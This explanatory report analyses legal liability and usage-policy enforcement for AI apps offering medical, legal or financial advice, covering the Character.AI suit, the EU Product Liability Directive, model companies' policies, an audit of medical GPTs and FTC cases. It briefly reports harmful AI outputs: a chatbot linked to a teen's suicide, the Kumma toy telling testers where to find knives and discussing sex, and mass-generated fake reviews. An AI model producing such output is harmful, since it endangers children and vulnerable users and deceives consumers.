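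Google's connection to Character.AI was unusually close. The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a chatbot model that Google refused to release publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. The complaint alleges that Character.AI's model originated at Google, and that Google also contributed intellectual property and supplied computing power without which the app "wouldn't be a product". In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

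The judge held that copying technology Google had already published would not make Google a component supplier, but that Google's alleged direct contributions were enough for that claim to continue. The judge also treated Google's cloud services as support for the allegation that it had taken a substantial part in the integration. This is the least convincing step in the ruling, because many AI companies rent computing power, and renting it out does not normally involve designing the customer's app. The company that helped design Saturn's seats arguably had more influence on the finished product.

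The judge also allowed Garcia to claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it, and routine business services don't count. The judge relied on allegations that Google's employees had researched the dangers of its models and that the company had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. In 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar claim against Twitter, whose services were open to everyone on the same terms.

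Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury decided whether that was true. The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue, which required assuming that Garcia's allegations were correct. In January 2026 the companies disclosed settlements in five cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The terms are confidential. The judge dismissed Garcia's case that month. Other judges can follow the earlier ruling that let the case continue, but they do not have to.

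The mole app's maker rents its model on the same terms as thousands of other customers, and nobody at the model company helped design the app, so under the general rule the model company would probably owe an injured user nothing. The user could argue that the model itself was defective, citing the poor results that Andrei and colleagues got on skin cancers. The model company would reply that a general model is not defective merely because it fails at a job nobody promised it could do. That defence would be much weaker if the company's engineers had helped adapt the model to skin photographs, or if its salespeople had recommended it for diagnosis.

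### Indemnities and app makers without money

Even when a model company is liable, its contract may include an indemnity clause, which requires the app maker to cover the model company's losses from certain claims. For example, the app maker might agree to pay the model company's legal fees, settlements and damages if a user sues over the app. The clause does not bind the user, who can still sue both companies.

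A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that the app maker chose the use, wrote the advertisement and could have tested the app, so it should bear the cost of getting those things wrong. But an indemnity is of little use if the company that gave it can't pay.

If a court awards a mole app user $500,000 and the app maker has $20,000 and no insurance, the user recovers 4% of the award unless someone else is also liable. If the model company is also liable, some states make each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, while others let the user collect the full award from either. The table is for a case where the jury assigns the model company 20% of the fault.

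| Who is liable | App maker pays | Model company pays | User recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker only | $20,000 | $0 | 4% |
| Both, each for its own share | $20,000 | $100,000 | 24% |
| Both, each for the full award | $20,000 | $480,000 | 100% |

In the last two rows, the model company could demand its money back under the indemnity, but the app maker would have nothing left.

The indemnity can reduce what the user collects. Suppose the model company spends $300,000 on lawyers and wins. If the clause covers those fees, the model company can claim them from the app maker, which then owes $800,000, including the user's $500,000 award. If the two creditors share the app maker's $20,000 in proportion to their claims, the user gets $12,500, or 2.5% of the award.

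Many such cases would never reach a court. US injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, often about a third. A third of $20,000 would not pay for the medical experts needed to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

Suing the app maker's owners is difficult, because companies are formed partly to protect their owners from the company's debts. In *Garcia*, the judge explained that Florida courts set this protection aside only if the owners dominated the company, used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so. An owner who personally wrote a false advertisement can be liable for that act, but may not have much money either.

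Insurance is the more practical solution. An insurer could pay the full $500,000 and might refuse to cover an untested app. But US law does not generally require app makers to carry liability insurance, and an ordinary business policy may exclude claims over professional advice.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI is much larger than the mole app's maker and was valued at $1 billion in 2023, but it also ran out of money. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Lawsuits were only part of the problem, as the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month by August, according to figures from 404 Media in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

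Bankruptcy freezes private lawsuits, and the people suing become creditors. Lenders with a claim on particular assets and the professionals who run the bankruptcy generally get paid first. Character.AI filed with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bids for the platform and for a separate licence to Disney total just over $52 million. But the platform bid, worth more than $32 million, includes only $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If injured users' claims add much to the debt, creditors may not be paid in full.

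The buyer is unlikely to cover the shortfall. Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Someone hurt before the sale would generally have to claim against the sale proceeds, even though the new owner would still be running the same app. The buyer's protection has limits. In 2016, a federal appeals court let some General Motors customers sue the company that had bought its business in bankruptcy, because the old company had not told them about a defect it knew or should have known about.

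Having Google as a second defendant was therefore valuable to the families who settled in January, although how much each defendant paid is confidential. Later users might not have had the same advantage, because Character.AI had moved from developing its own models to adapting open-weight ones in order to save money. A company that releases a model for anyone to download has usually done much less for a particular app than Google allegedly did for Character.AI.

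Bankruptcy can also interrupt a case against a much smaller company. In May 2026 a judge paused a suit by voice actors against Lovo, an AI voice generator, after it filed for bankruptcy with estimated assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). The actors accuse Lovo of misusing their voices rather than injuring them, but an injured user would face the same delay. Lovo's estimated assets would cover less than half of a $500,000 award, even if it had no other creditors.

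### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's phone or on a remote server, so an injured user in the EU can avoid much of the American argument about whether an app is a product.

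Some of that argument will continue, however, because information on its own is still not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The mole app's maker could argue that its verdict, like that advice, is only information. But the app is software that produces a verdict from the user's own photograph, unlike a newspaper, which prints the same text for everyone.

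A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, so claiming that the mole app is "as accurate as a dermatologist" raises the standard it has to meet. They also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm fails to do so. The company's terms cannot exclude its liability to an injured person, and the preamble to the directive says that warnings alone do not make a defective product safe.

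The directive also makes a case easier to prove. If a user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, such as test results and system prompts. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, or if the product does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the user has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

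The missing medical device certificate could therefore help a mole app user in court. The app maker avoided an assessment that exists partly to catch devices that miss diseases, so the user could ask the court to presume that the app was defective. If the court agreed, the maker would have to prove otherwise without any tests of its own.

Under the directive, a model company can be liable as the maker of a component if its model was defective and made the app defective. The user does not have to show, as they would under the American exception, that the model company took a substantial part in the app's design. The model company has a defence if the app's design or the app maker's instructions caused the defect. If both companies are liable, the user can collect the full amount from either, as in the last row of the table above. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied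 outside a commercial activity, but an app maker that builds a commercial product on such software is still responsible for the product.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it does not help the tenant with the wrong deadline. Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive, requires apps to meet the reasonable expectations that their advertising creates. It entitles the tenant to a repair, a price reduction or an end to the contract, but leaves compensation to national law. French law allows compensation for financial loss relatively readily, while German law usually requires a contract or a more specific legal basis.

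A user harmed by a version of the app that went on the market before December 9 must rely on the old rules, although an app that is substantially changed later can count as a new product. Member states must also put the directive into national law by that date. If a country is late, a user there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. But the national court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the user may have a claim against the state for the delay.

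In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped more people with financial losses by making it easier to prove fault and causation in claims under national law. It announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. By October 2026, EU lawmakers were divided over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Until they agree, an EU user who loses money because of a legal or financial app has to prove the case under existing national rules.

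## What model companies' terms require, and how they are enforced

A model company can cut off an app that breaks its usage policy without waiting for a regulator or an injured user to act. The large model companies all restrict professional advice or false claims of expertise in some way, but none of the four policies compared here requires an app maker to test its product before advertising it.

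### Four policies compared

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, bar customers from building or offering AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Customers also may not state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. A separate rule forbids automating high-stakes actions in areas including medicine, law, credit and insurance without human review.

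Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It lists "high-risk AI recommendations", which include diagnosing a condition, advising someone on a particular legal matter and recommending that someone buy or sell a specific investment. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review each one before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The reviewer needs a licence if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice. The customer must also tell the recipient clearly that AI produced the advice. The current version of the policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

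Anthropic's requirements don't cover general information, wellness content, internal drafts, or help understanding a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. An app can therefore explain what melanomas tend to look like without a reviewer, but it needs one to judge a user's photograph. Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim, also need no review.

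Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) addresses advertising more directly than the other policies. It prohibits "misleading claims of expertise or capability" in areas such as health, finance and law, but only if someone makes them "in order to deceive". An app maker that believes its untested slogan probably doesn't break this rule, although the FTC could still charge it with deception. Google's other terms can be stricter. In 2025, its terms for cloud customers barred them from using its generative AI for clinical purposes or as a substitute for professional medical advice.

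Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, prohibits the unauthorised or unlicensed practice of any profession, including medicine, law and finance. This mostly repeats licensing law, because an app breaks the rule only if it gives advice without a licence that the law already requires.

| Policy | Rule on professional advice | Rule on false claims | Testing before marketing |
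|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No tools that give others licensed advice without appropriate professional involvement | No implying that the AI holds credentials; no deceit or fraud | Not required |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | A qualified person reviews each high-risk recommendation before delivery | No deceptive products or misrepresented credentials; chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Not required |
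| Google, December 2024 | Human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights | No misleading claims of expertise made in order to deceive | Not required |
| Meta (Llama 4), April 2025 | No unlicensed practice of a profession | No intentional deception; app makers must disclose known dangers | Not required |

Many other open-weight models come with standard software licences that don't restrict their use. In August 2025, OpenAI released open-weight models called gpt-oss, with a usage policy that only requires users to obey the law. These models can't read photographs, so they wouldn't work for the mole app, but the maker of a legal chatbot could switch to them and avoid OpenAI's rule on professional advice.

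### Supervision instead of testing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms require a professional to check the advice but don't regulate how accurate the app is. An app maker can comply by hiring a professional without testing its app, and still needs the professional even after a successful clinical trial. The professional's review protects users if it catches the app's mistakes, but a dermatologist who sees only a blurred phone photograph will miss some of them.

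Having a dermatologist review each photograph is also expensive. If the dermatologist earned $200 an hour and spent 90 seconds on each one, a review would cost $5, and two a month would use up the mole app's entire $9.99 subscription. An app maker that obeyed Anthropic's rule would be running a different business, an online dermatology clinic with AI assistance, though that may be a better product.

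The companies' general contracts come closer to imposing a duty to test. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business agreement makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating whether output is accurate and appropriate for the customer's use. An archived version of Anthropic's business terms gives customers a similar responsibility "before using or sharing Outputs". It also requires customers to warn users not to rely on factual statements without independently checking them, which is hard to reconcile with an app's promise to match a dermatologist.

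Neither contract specifies what the evaluation should involve, how well the app must perform, or whether anyone else should see the results. An app maker could test the app on three photographs and decide that the output was appropriate. The clauses mainly ensure that if the app performs badly, the app maker can't blame the model company for failing to check it.

OpenAI has a stronger rule on advertising for products it hosts. Anyone can make a customised version of ChatGPT, called a GPT, and offer it in OpenAI's GPT Store. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require whatever the builder publishes about it to be "complete, accurate, and not misleading". The *App Developer Terms* (2025) likewise require developers who connect their own software to ChatGPT to keep their published information accurate. Neither rule requires evidence for a claim, and neither covers the mole app, which its maker sells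 through phone app stores.

OpenAI also states in its service terms that it does not intend customers to use its services to diagnose or treat illness. The next sentence makes customers responsible for obeying the law when they use the services in medicine, so the statement is not a ban. OpenAI probably included it to keep the model itself from counting as a medical device, since American and European rules both depend on a product's intended purpose. Similarly, hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare may not use it to analyse medical images or rely mainly on its output. Those restrictions closely follow the FDA's conditions for exempting doctors' software from device regulation.

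### What counts as licensed advice

OpenAI's main rule depends on two undefined phrases. One is "requires a license", which is uncertain because licensing law does not clearly separate giving information from practicing a profession.

The other phrase, "appropriate involvement", is also vague. It could mean that a dermatologist approves every assessment, checks a sample each week, or once helped to write the system prompt. Anthropic's policy is clearer because it requires review before delivery.

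The difference would matter to a business like Nolla, whose AI prescribes acne treatments under Utah's pilot programme. After the first 100 patients, physicians review prescriptions only once the AI has issued them. If a company ran such a service on Anthropic's model, the later stages would break Anthropic's policy even though the state had agreed to them. Under OpenAI's policy, the company could argue that the physicians' later review was appropriate involvement, or that the advice no longer required a licence because the state had suspended its rules.

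OpenAI can also grant particular partners exceptions for beneficial uses, after considering the proposed use and its safeguards. An app maker with good test results could therefore ask for permission to operate with less supervision. The policy's only worked example concerns national security and law enforcement, so it gives little idea of what evidence a medical company would need.

### The supposed ban on medical and legal advice

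The previous version of OpenAI's rule caused much confusion. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), effective October 29, prohibited using its services for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement, but didn't specify who was providing advice to whom. Because the policy covered ordinary ChatGPT users as well as businesses, people could read it as forbidding them to ask about their own symptoms or lawsuits.

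Rumours spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. Some lawyers celebrated the supposed ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), but ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reported OpenAI's reply that the model's behaviour had not changed.

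Since January 2024, OpenAI had already barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified professional's review and a disclosure that AI was involved. The October 2025 text replaced "review" with "involvement" and dropped the disclosure requirement, which made the rule more permissive in some respects.

The ambiguity could have hurt users in court. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer at Holtzman Vogel, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice for breaking its terms. The 2026 wording makes such a countersuit much harder, because it covers only people who build or offer tools that advise others. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own eviction clearly doesn't break the new rule. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change only as clarifying its requirements for high-stakes uses.

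The revised clause, however, no longer seems to cover people who advertise themselves as lawyers or doctors while getting their answers from ChatGPT, because they aren't offering anyone an AI tool. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* had predicted that the October rule would restrict them. OpenAI's bans on fraud and impersonation may still cover them.

The rule also treats OpenAI's customers differently from OpenAI. ChatGPT discusses users' symptoms without a doctor reviewing its answers, but an app maker may not sell tailored medical advice from the same model without such a review. The clause depends on what a tool does, so even an honestly advertised symptom checker would break it. This weakens one defence OpenAI could offer, that it does not sell ChatGPT as a doctor. OpenAI could also point out that it can correct problems in its own product quickly.

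*OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a client alert on the October version from the law firm Baker Donelson, advised companies not to market AI tools as providing regulated professional guidance. That was sensible advice, but OpenAI's rule at the time covered providing advice and did not mention how companies described their tools. The 2026 sentence on credentials covers some of these descriptions. An app maker that calls its product a "licensed AI therapist" now breaks the policy through its marketing alone. The sentence does not cover "as accurate as a dermatologist", which claims an ability rather than a credential.

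### Why users cannot enforce the rules

If a mole app breaks the model company's policy, the app's users normally can't sue over the violation. The policy is part of a contract between the model company and the app maker, and generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

American courts let outsiders sue on a contract only if the parties intended to benefit them. As evidence of that intent, a user could point to OpenAI's heading for its ban on unlicensed advice, "Protect people". But OpenAI's business agreement states that it has no intended third-party beneficiaries and gives no third party a right to sue. California law governs the agreement for most customers, and the state's Supreme Court requires an outsider to show, among other things, that benefiting them was a motivating purpose of the contract, which the clause makes very difficult. Irish law, which governs the agreement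 for customers in the EU, generally doesn't let outsiders sue on a contract.

Even a user with the right to sue would gain little, because the agreement lets OpenAI suspend a customer that breaks its policies but does not require it to. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer first, and to restore access promptly once the customer fixes the problem.

The contract protects OpenAI much more than its customers. If a third party brings a claim related to a customer's app, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, even if the customer followed every rule, and the contract sets no limit on those costs. OpenAI's liability to the customer usually can't exceed what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the mole app had 4,000 subscribers who each checked five moles a month, at the $0.0045 per case that Dolphin and Knowles paid, its maker would pay about $1,080 a year for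 the model and usually couldn't recover more than that from OpenAI.

A user suing the app maker for negligence could still use the policy as evidence. If the app maker agreed to involve a professional and then didn't, it will struggle to argue that it had no reason to think one was necessary.

Users can also report an app to the model company, though the company may not act. This is simple for GPTs, because ChatGPT has a reporting feature. Users of other apps may not know where to complain, because they first have to find out whose model the app runs on. Anthropic requires customers to disclose that they use AI but not whose AI, and OpenAI's agreement prohibits customers from naming OpenAI in their marketing without written permission.

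### How OpenAI stopped reviewing apps in advance

OpenAI once required developers to get approval before launching an app. The changelog in its current policy shows how this system grew and then ended within about two years:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | OpenAI adds detailed requirements for particular uses |
| November 2021 | It revises its lists of uses that it almost always approves and uses that it disallows |
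| March 2022 | It reorganises the rules under the heading "App Review" |
| October 25, 2022 | Developers must still submit apps but no longer have to wait for approval |
| November 9, 2022 | OpenAI stops requiring registration and relies on automated and manual monitoring |
| February 2023 | It gives more specific guidance on prohibited activities in high-risk industries |
| November 20, 2026 | It requires approval for services that give others direct access to its models, and for national security and law enforcement uses |

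OpenAI ended its registration process three weeks before it released ChatGPT, so most apps now built on its models never went through it.

Under that process, OpenAI could cut off developers who didn't comply. In 2021, it told the programmer Jason Rohrer to add filters and monitoring to Project December, a website where people could talk to simulations of the dead. Rohrer refused and lost access to the model. But the changelog doesn't record how many apps OpenAI rejected or why it stopped reviewing them, so it doesn't show whether the process kept untested medical products off the market.

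Monitoring has an advantage over a single review because an app can change the day after approval. It is less useful for checking whether an app maker involves a professional. A model company that examines the mole app's requests can see the photograph and the answer, "looks benign", but not whether a dermatologist reads that answer before the user does. That would happen after the answer leaves the company's computers, so someone has to ask the app maker. False credentials are easier to catch, because if a chatbot tells a user it is a licensed doctor, the model company's own systems generated that text.

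The approval requirement that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 covers companies that pass on direct access to its models. Under the policy, an app doesn't need approval merely because it uses those models for its features, so the requirement does not restore the old process. Developers must submit their apps to be listed in ChatGPT's app directory, but the developer terms let OpenAI choose whether to review or test them.

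### The audit of medical chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI's rules should be easiest to enforce in the GPT Store, because OpenAI hosts every chatbot there, can read its instructions and description, and can remove it at any time without notice. The audit by Ogundoyin and colleagues, published in May 2026, is the most detailed public evidence of how well enforcement works there for medical products.

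The researchers searched the store in January 2026 using 171 medical terms and found 9,245 GPTs. After removing irrelevant ones by hand, they had 6,233. OpenAI limits how many messages an account can send, so testing them all would have taken over a year. They instead chose 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the range and 250 from the bottom.

To look for policy breaches, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each chatbot's name, description and suggested opening questions, along with the relevant part of OpenAI's policy and a scoring guide. Gemini rated the risk of misuse in four categories (health consultations, scams, privacy violations and illicit activities). The researchers counted a chatbot as in breach if its score exceeded 0.45.

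| Group | Chatbots sampled | Judged in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Most used | 1,000 | 54.3% |
| Middle | 250 | 48.0% |
| Least used | 250 | 33.6% |
| All | 1,500 | 49.8% |

Two-thirds of the sample came from the most used group, so the overall figure describes only the sample, not the whole store. If the chatbots outside that group broke the rules at a rate between those of the middle and bottom groups, the figure for all 6,233 would be between 37% and 49%.

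The audit also tested accuracy by giving each chatbot a clinical scenario from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, five times. Gemini scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92, but about a quarter of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower. Five scored zero because they refused to give medical advice, though they were arguably the ones following OpenAI's policy most carefully.

Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, accuracy was almost unrelated to popularity. The correlation between accuracy and the number of conversations was −0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with positive and negative reviews were −0.03 and −0.04 respectively, but these appear to use the number of reviews, which rises almost exactly in line with use. Comparing accuracy with each chatbot's average star rating would better test whether users notice mistakes. Most of the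 chatbots also had similar, high accuracy scores, so there was little difference for ratings to reflect, and 91% of the full 6,233 had no rating.

Only 73 of the 170 medical GPTs that could send information to outside services had a privacy policy that the researchers could open.

### How far to trust the 49.8%

The breach rate depends on what OpenAI's policy means. Ogundoyin and colleagues acknowledge that the policy is vague (it is unclear, for example, whether a disclaimer makes a difference), so they wrote their own criteria. They summarise the rule as prohibiting "providing medical advice", but the text in force when they collected the data allowed such advice if a licensed professional was appropriately involved. A name and a short description seldom reveal whether one is, so Gemini's classifications were based on whether a chatbot looked as if it would break the rules.

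The 0.45 threshold doesn't come from the policy either. The researchers set it using k-means clustering, which split the scores into two groups so that each score was closer to its own group's average than to the other's. The boundary falls halfway between the two averages, so averages of 0.1 and 0.8, for example, would give a boundary of 0.45. The method always produces two groups, even if every chatbot complies or every chatbot breaks the rules, so the boundary doesn't show where a breach begins.

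The two groups' scores were far apart, so moving the threshold slightly would probably not change the audit's result much. The researchers also had experts review chatbots that scored near the threshold, and the experts mostly agreed with the classification.

In a second check, the researchers reviewed a random 20% of the chatbots by hand and report that they agreed with Gemini in 89.5% to 92% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.95. Kappa adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, so it can't be higher than the raw rate of agreement. At least one of those numbers must be wrong or describe a different comparison. The reviewers also applied the same criteria as Gemini, so their agreement shows that the criteria are usable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would interpret its policy the same way.

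The paper also contains an unexplained contradiction. It describes the most used group of chatbots as having slightly lower risk scores than the others, yet that group has the highest breach rate.

Finally, the audit didn't measure harm, because the researchers didn't read real conversations or follow patients. The number of chatbots is also a poor guide to how many people are at risk, since 86% of the 6,233 had fewer than 100 conversations and only 15 had 100,000 or more.

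The audit shows that about half of these products presented themselves in ways that looked like breaches of OpenAI's rules to an AI model and to the researchers who checked its work, and that OpenAI was still hosting them. It does not establish that the products broke the rules. OpenAI may have been enforcing its policy weakly, or it may read the policy more narrowly than the researchers do. Repeating the audit under the November 2026 wording would help distinguish these explanations, because anyone can check whether a chatbot's name or description claims a professional credential.

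Some enforcement would probably be easy, because a few accounts published many of the medical GPTs. One account had published 690 of them, and the 20 most prolific accounts had published 26% of the total, so OpenAI could review that share by contacting the holders of those 20 accounts.

### Known enforcement cases

The clearest public example of a model company cutting off an app maker is OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, which makes an AI teddy bear. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of AI toys. FoloToy's $99 bear, Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, had told testers where to find knives and how to light matches, and had discussed sexual topics in detail. Within days, OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies.

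FoloToy withdrew its toys and announced a safety audit. The bear was back on sale before the end of the month, reportedly running on newer OpenAI models. OpenAI's suspension was quick and had an immediate effect, but it came after outsiders had bought the toy, tested it and published the results. The public doesn't know what FoloToy had to show to regain access.

In January 2024 OpenAI suspended an earlier customer, Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. OpenAI prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent, and it suspended Delphi even though the site told visitors that they were talking to an AI. This suspension also followed press coverage.

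No model company appears to have publicly announced suspending an app for selling unsupervised medical, legal or financial advice. DoNotPay would have been an obvious candidate because it connected its "robot lawyer" to ChatGPT, and by March 2023 OpenAI's policy prohibited tailored legal advice without a qualified person's review. The FTC's published account of its case against DoNotPay doesn't appear to mention any action by OpenAI.

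The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that such suspensions don't happen. Anthropic can warn a customer or slow, suspend or terminate its access, and a customer that is warned has little reason to publicise it. OpenAI's business agreement generally prevents either side from speaking publicly about the relationship without the other's written permission, although OpenAI did confirm FoloToy's suspension. Model companies publish reports about accounts they ban for cyberattacks and political influence campaigns, but they don't publish comparable figures for professional-advice apps. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of these apps the companies have investigated or how often they find a breach.

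After OpenAI suspends a customer, its agreement allows it to share information about content that broke its rules if this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. OpenAI could presumably use that clause to alert a medical regulator, though it has no duty to do so.

The mole app breaks Anthropic's policy because it delivers a diagnosis that no qualified person has reviewed. It probably breaks OpenAI's too, since judging whether a particular person's mole is benign looks like work for a licensed doctor. Its slogan is less clearly a breach of either policy. Excellent test results would not make up for the lack of a reviewer. If the model company noticed and cut the app off, the maker would lose its product immediately, faster than any regulator could penalize it. But the maker could then rent a different model or download an open-weight one, change a few lines of code and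 put the same app back on sale with the same advertisement.

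## Whether model companies should police the marketing

A usage policy lets a model company cut off a falsely advertised app but does not oblige it to look for one. The closest US law comes to such an obligation is the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, under which a company can violate the FTC Act by giving someone else the means to deceive consumers. In 2024 the FTC applied the doctrine to Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool. Fifteen months later the agency withdrew the case's central claims and adopted a narrower reading that poses little legal risk to most model companies.

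### Supplying the means of deception

The doctrine goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a company that sold shops clothing falsely labelled as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops knew the labels were false. The Court still held it responsible, because the shops' customers did not know. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), some suppliers in later cases sold things that were deceptive in themselves or had no honest use, such as mislabelled art, or punch boards made for illegal lotteries in shops. Others, such as the organisers of pyramid schemes, wrote false claims for people further down the chain to repeat.

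Rytr's tool, by contrast, drafted 43 kinds of text, from emails to story plots, and one of them was customer reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, a user who typed "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review in which a delighted owner said their dog smelled better and shed less. The user had supplied none of those details, so the FTC alleged that such reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month.

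The FTC charged Rytr with supplying the means of deception and with an unfair practice, meaning one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC approved an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, had said in a comment on the proposed order that fake reviews, including AI-written ones, make markets less efficient. It considered effective law enforcement one of the main factors in whether dishonest practices succeed.

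Even so, the FTC applied the doctrine more broadly than usual in this case. *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, points out that the FTC usually brings this kind of charge alongside another that alleges an underlying deception. Lekas, of the software trade association SIIA, wrote that the FTC appeared never to have used the theory against a product with honest uses before.

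### The dissents and the withdrawal

Ferguson and Holyoak voted against the case. Ferguson argued that under the FTC's theory, companies that sell pencils, printers or word processors would also be breaking the law, since someone might use any of them to write a false advertisement. He compared Rytr's tool to the Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy television programmes illegally. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that selling the recorder did not infringe copyright, because it had substantial lawful uses. Ferguson also warned that punishing a company for a tool that helps people write raises First Amendment concerns.

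*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) focuses on the missing evidence of harm. The FTC had not identified any posted reviews, so it had to assume that users published their drafts unchanged. But Rytr offered up to three versions of each draft, which makes more sense if users compare and edit them. Someone who read the shampoo draft might remember that their dog had actually been shedding more, and say so in the review.

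That plausibly describes an honest customer, but it doesn't explain the heaviest users. Someone who generated 83,000 reviews of movers can't have been describing their own moves. The FTC could probably have built a much stronger case by finding out where some of those reviews went.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, set aside the order against Rytr. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they concluded that the complaint had not described a violation. They accepted that a supplier can still be liable in at least three situations:

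- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It "knows, or has reason to know" that a customer will use its product to violate the Act.

The FTC used the doctrine again in May 2026, in the case about Cox Media Group's "Active Listening" service. The FTC's *Complaint* against MindSift, one of Cox's two suppliers, alleges that MindSift provided the service for Cox to resell, gave Cox sales lines such as "Where do you want us to listen?" and wrote replies to sceptical customers. MindSift's place in the supply chain resembled a model company's, but MindSift had written false claims itself. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) therefore describes the charge as a traditional use of the doctrine.

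The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Cox's suppliers set up governance programmes as well. The FTC (2026) refused because it considered the existing terms appropriate for the deceptive statements it had alleged. If the agency won't impose extra duties on companies that wrote false claims, it is unlikely to make model companies audit claims that other businesses wrote.

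### What model companies could still be liable for

A general model has many honest uses, so it is not inherently deceptive. Marketing material is a more realistic risk. Suppose a model company's salesperson tells the mole app's maker, without evidence, that the model "matches specialists at skin diagnosis", and the maker repeats this in its advertisement. The model company would then be in much the same position as MindSift. A customer story on its website that repeated an app's untested accuracy figure could cause similar trouble. (In the EU, as William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains, a company's own marketing can defeat a disclaimer in its terms.)

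Model companies also have to be honest about how often their models make mistakes. DiResta (2026) writes in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that under the FTC's July 2026 proposal on AI accuracy, wrong answers do not by themselves break the law, but a company can deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely its model is to give them.

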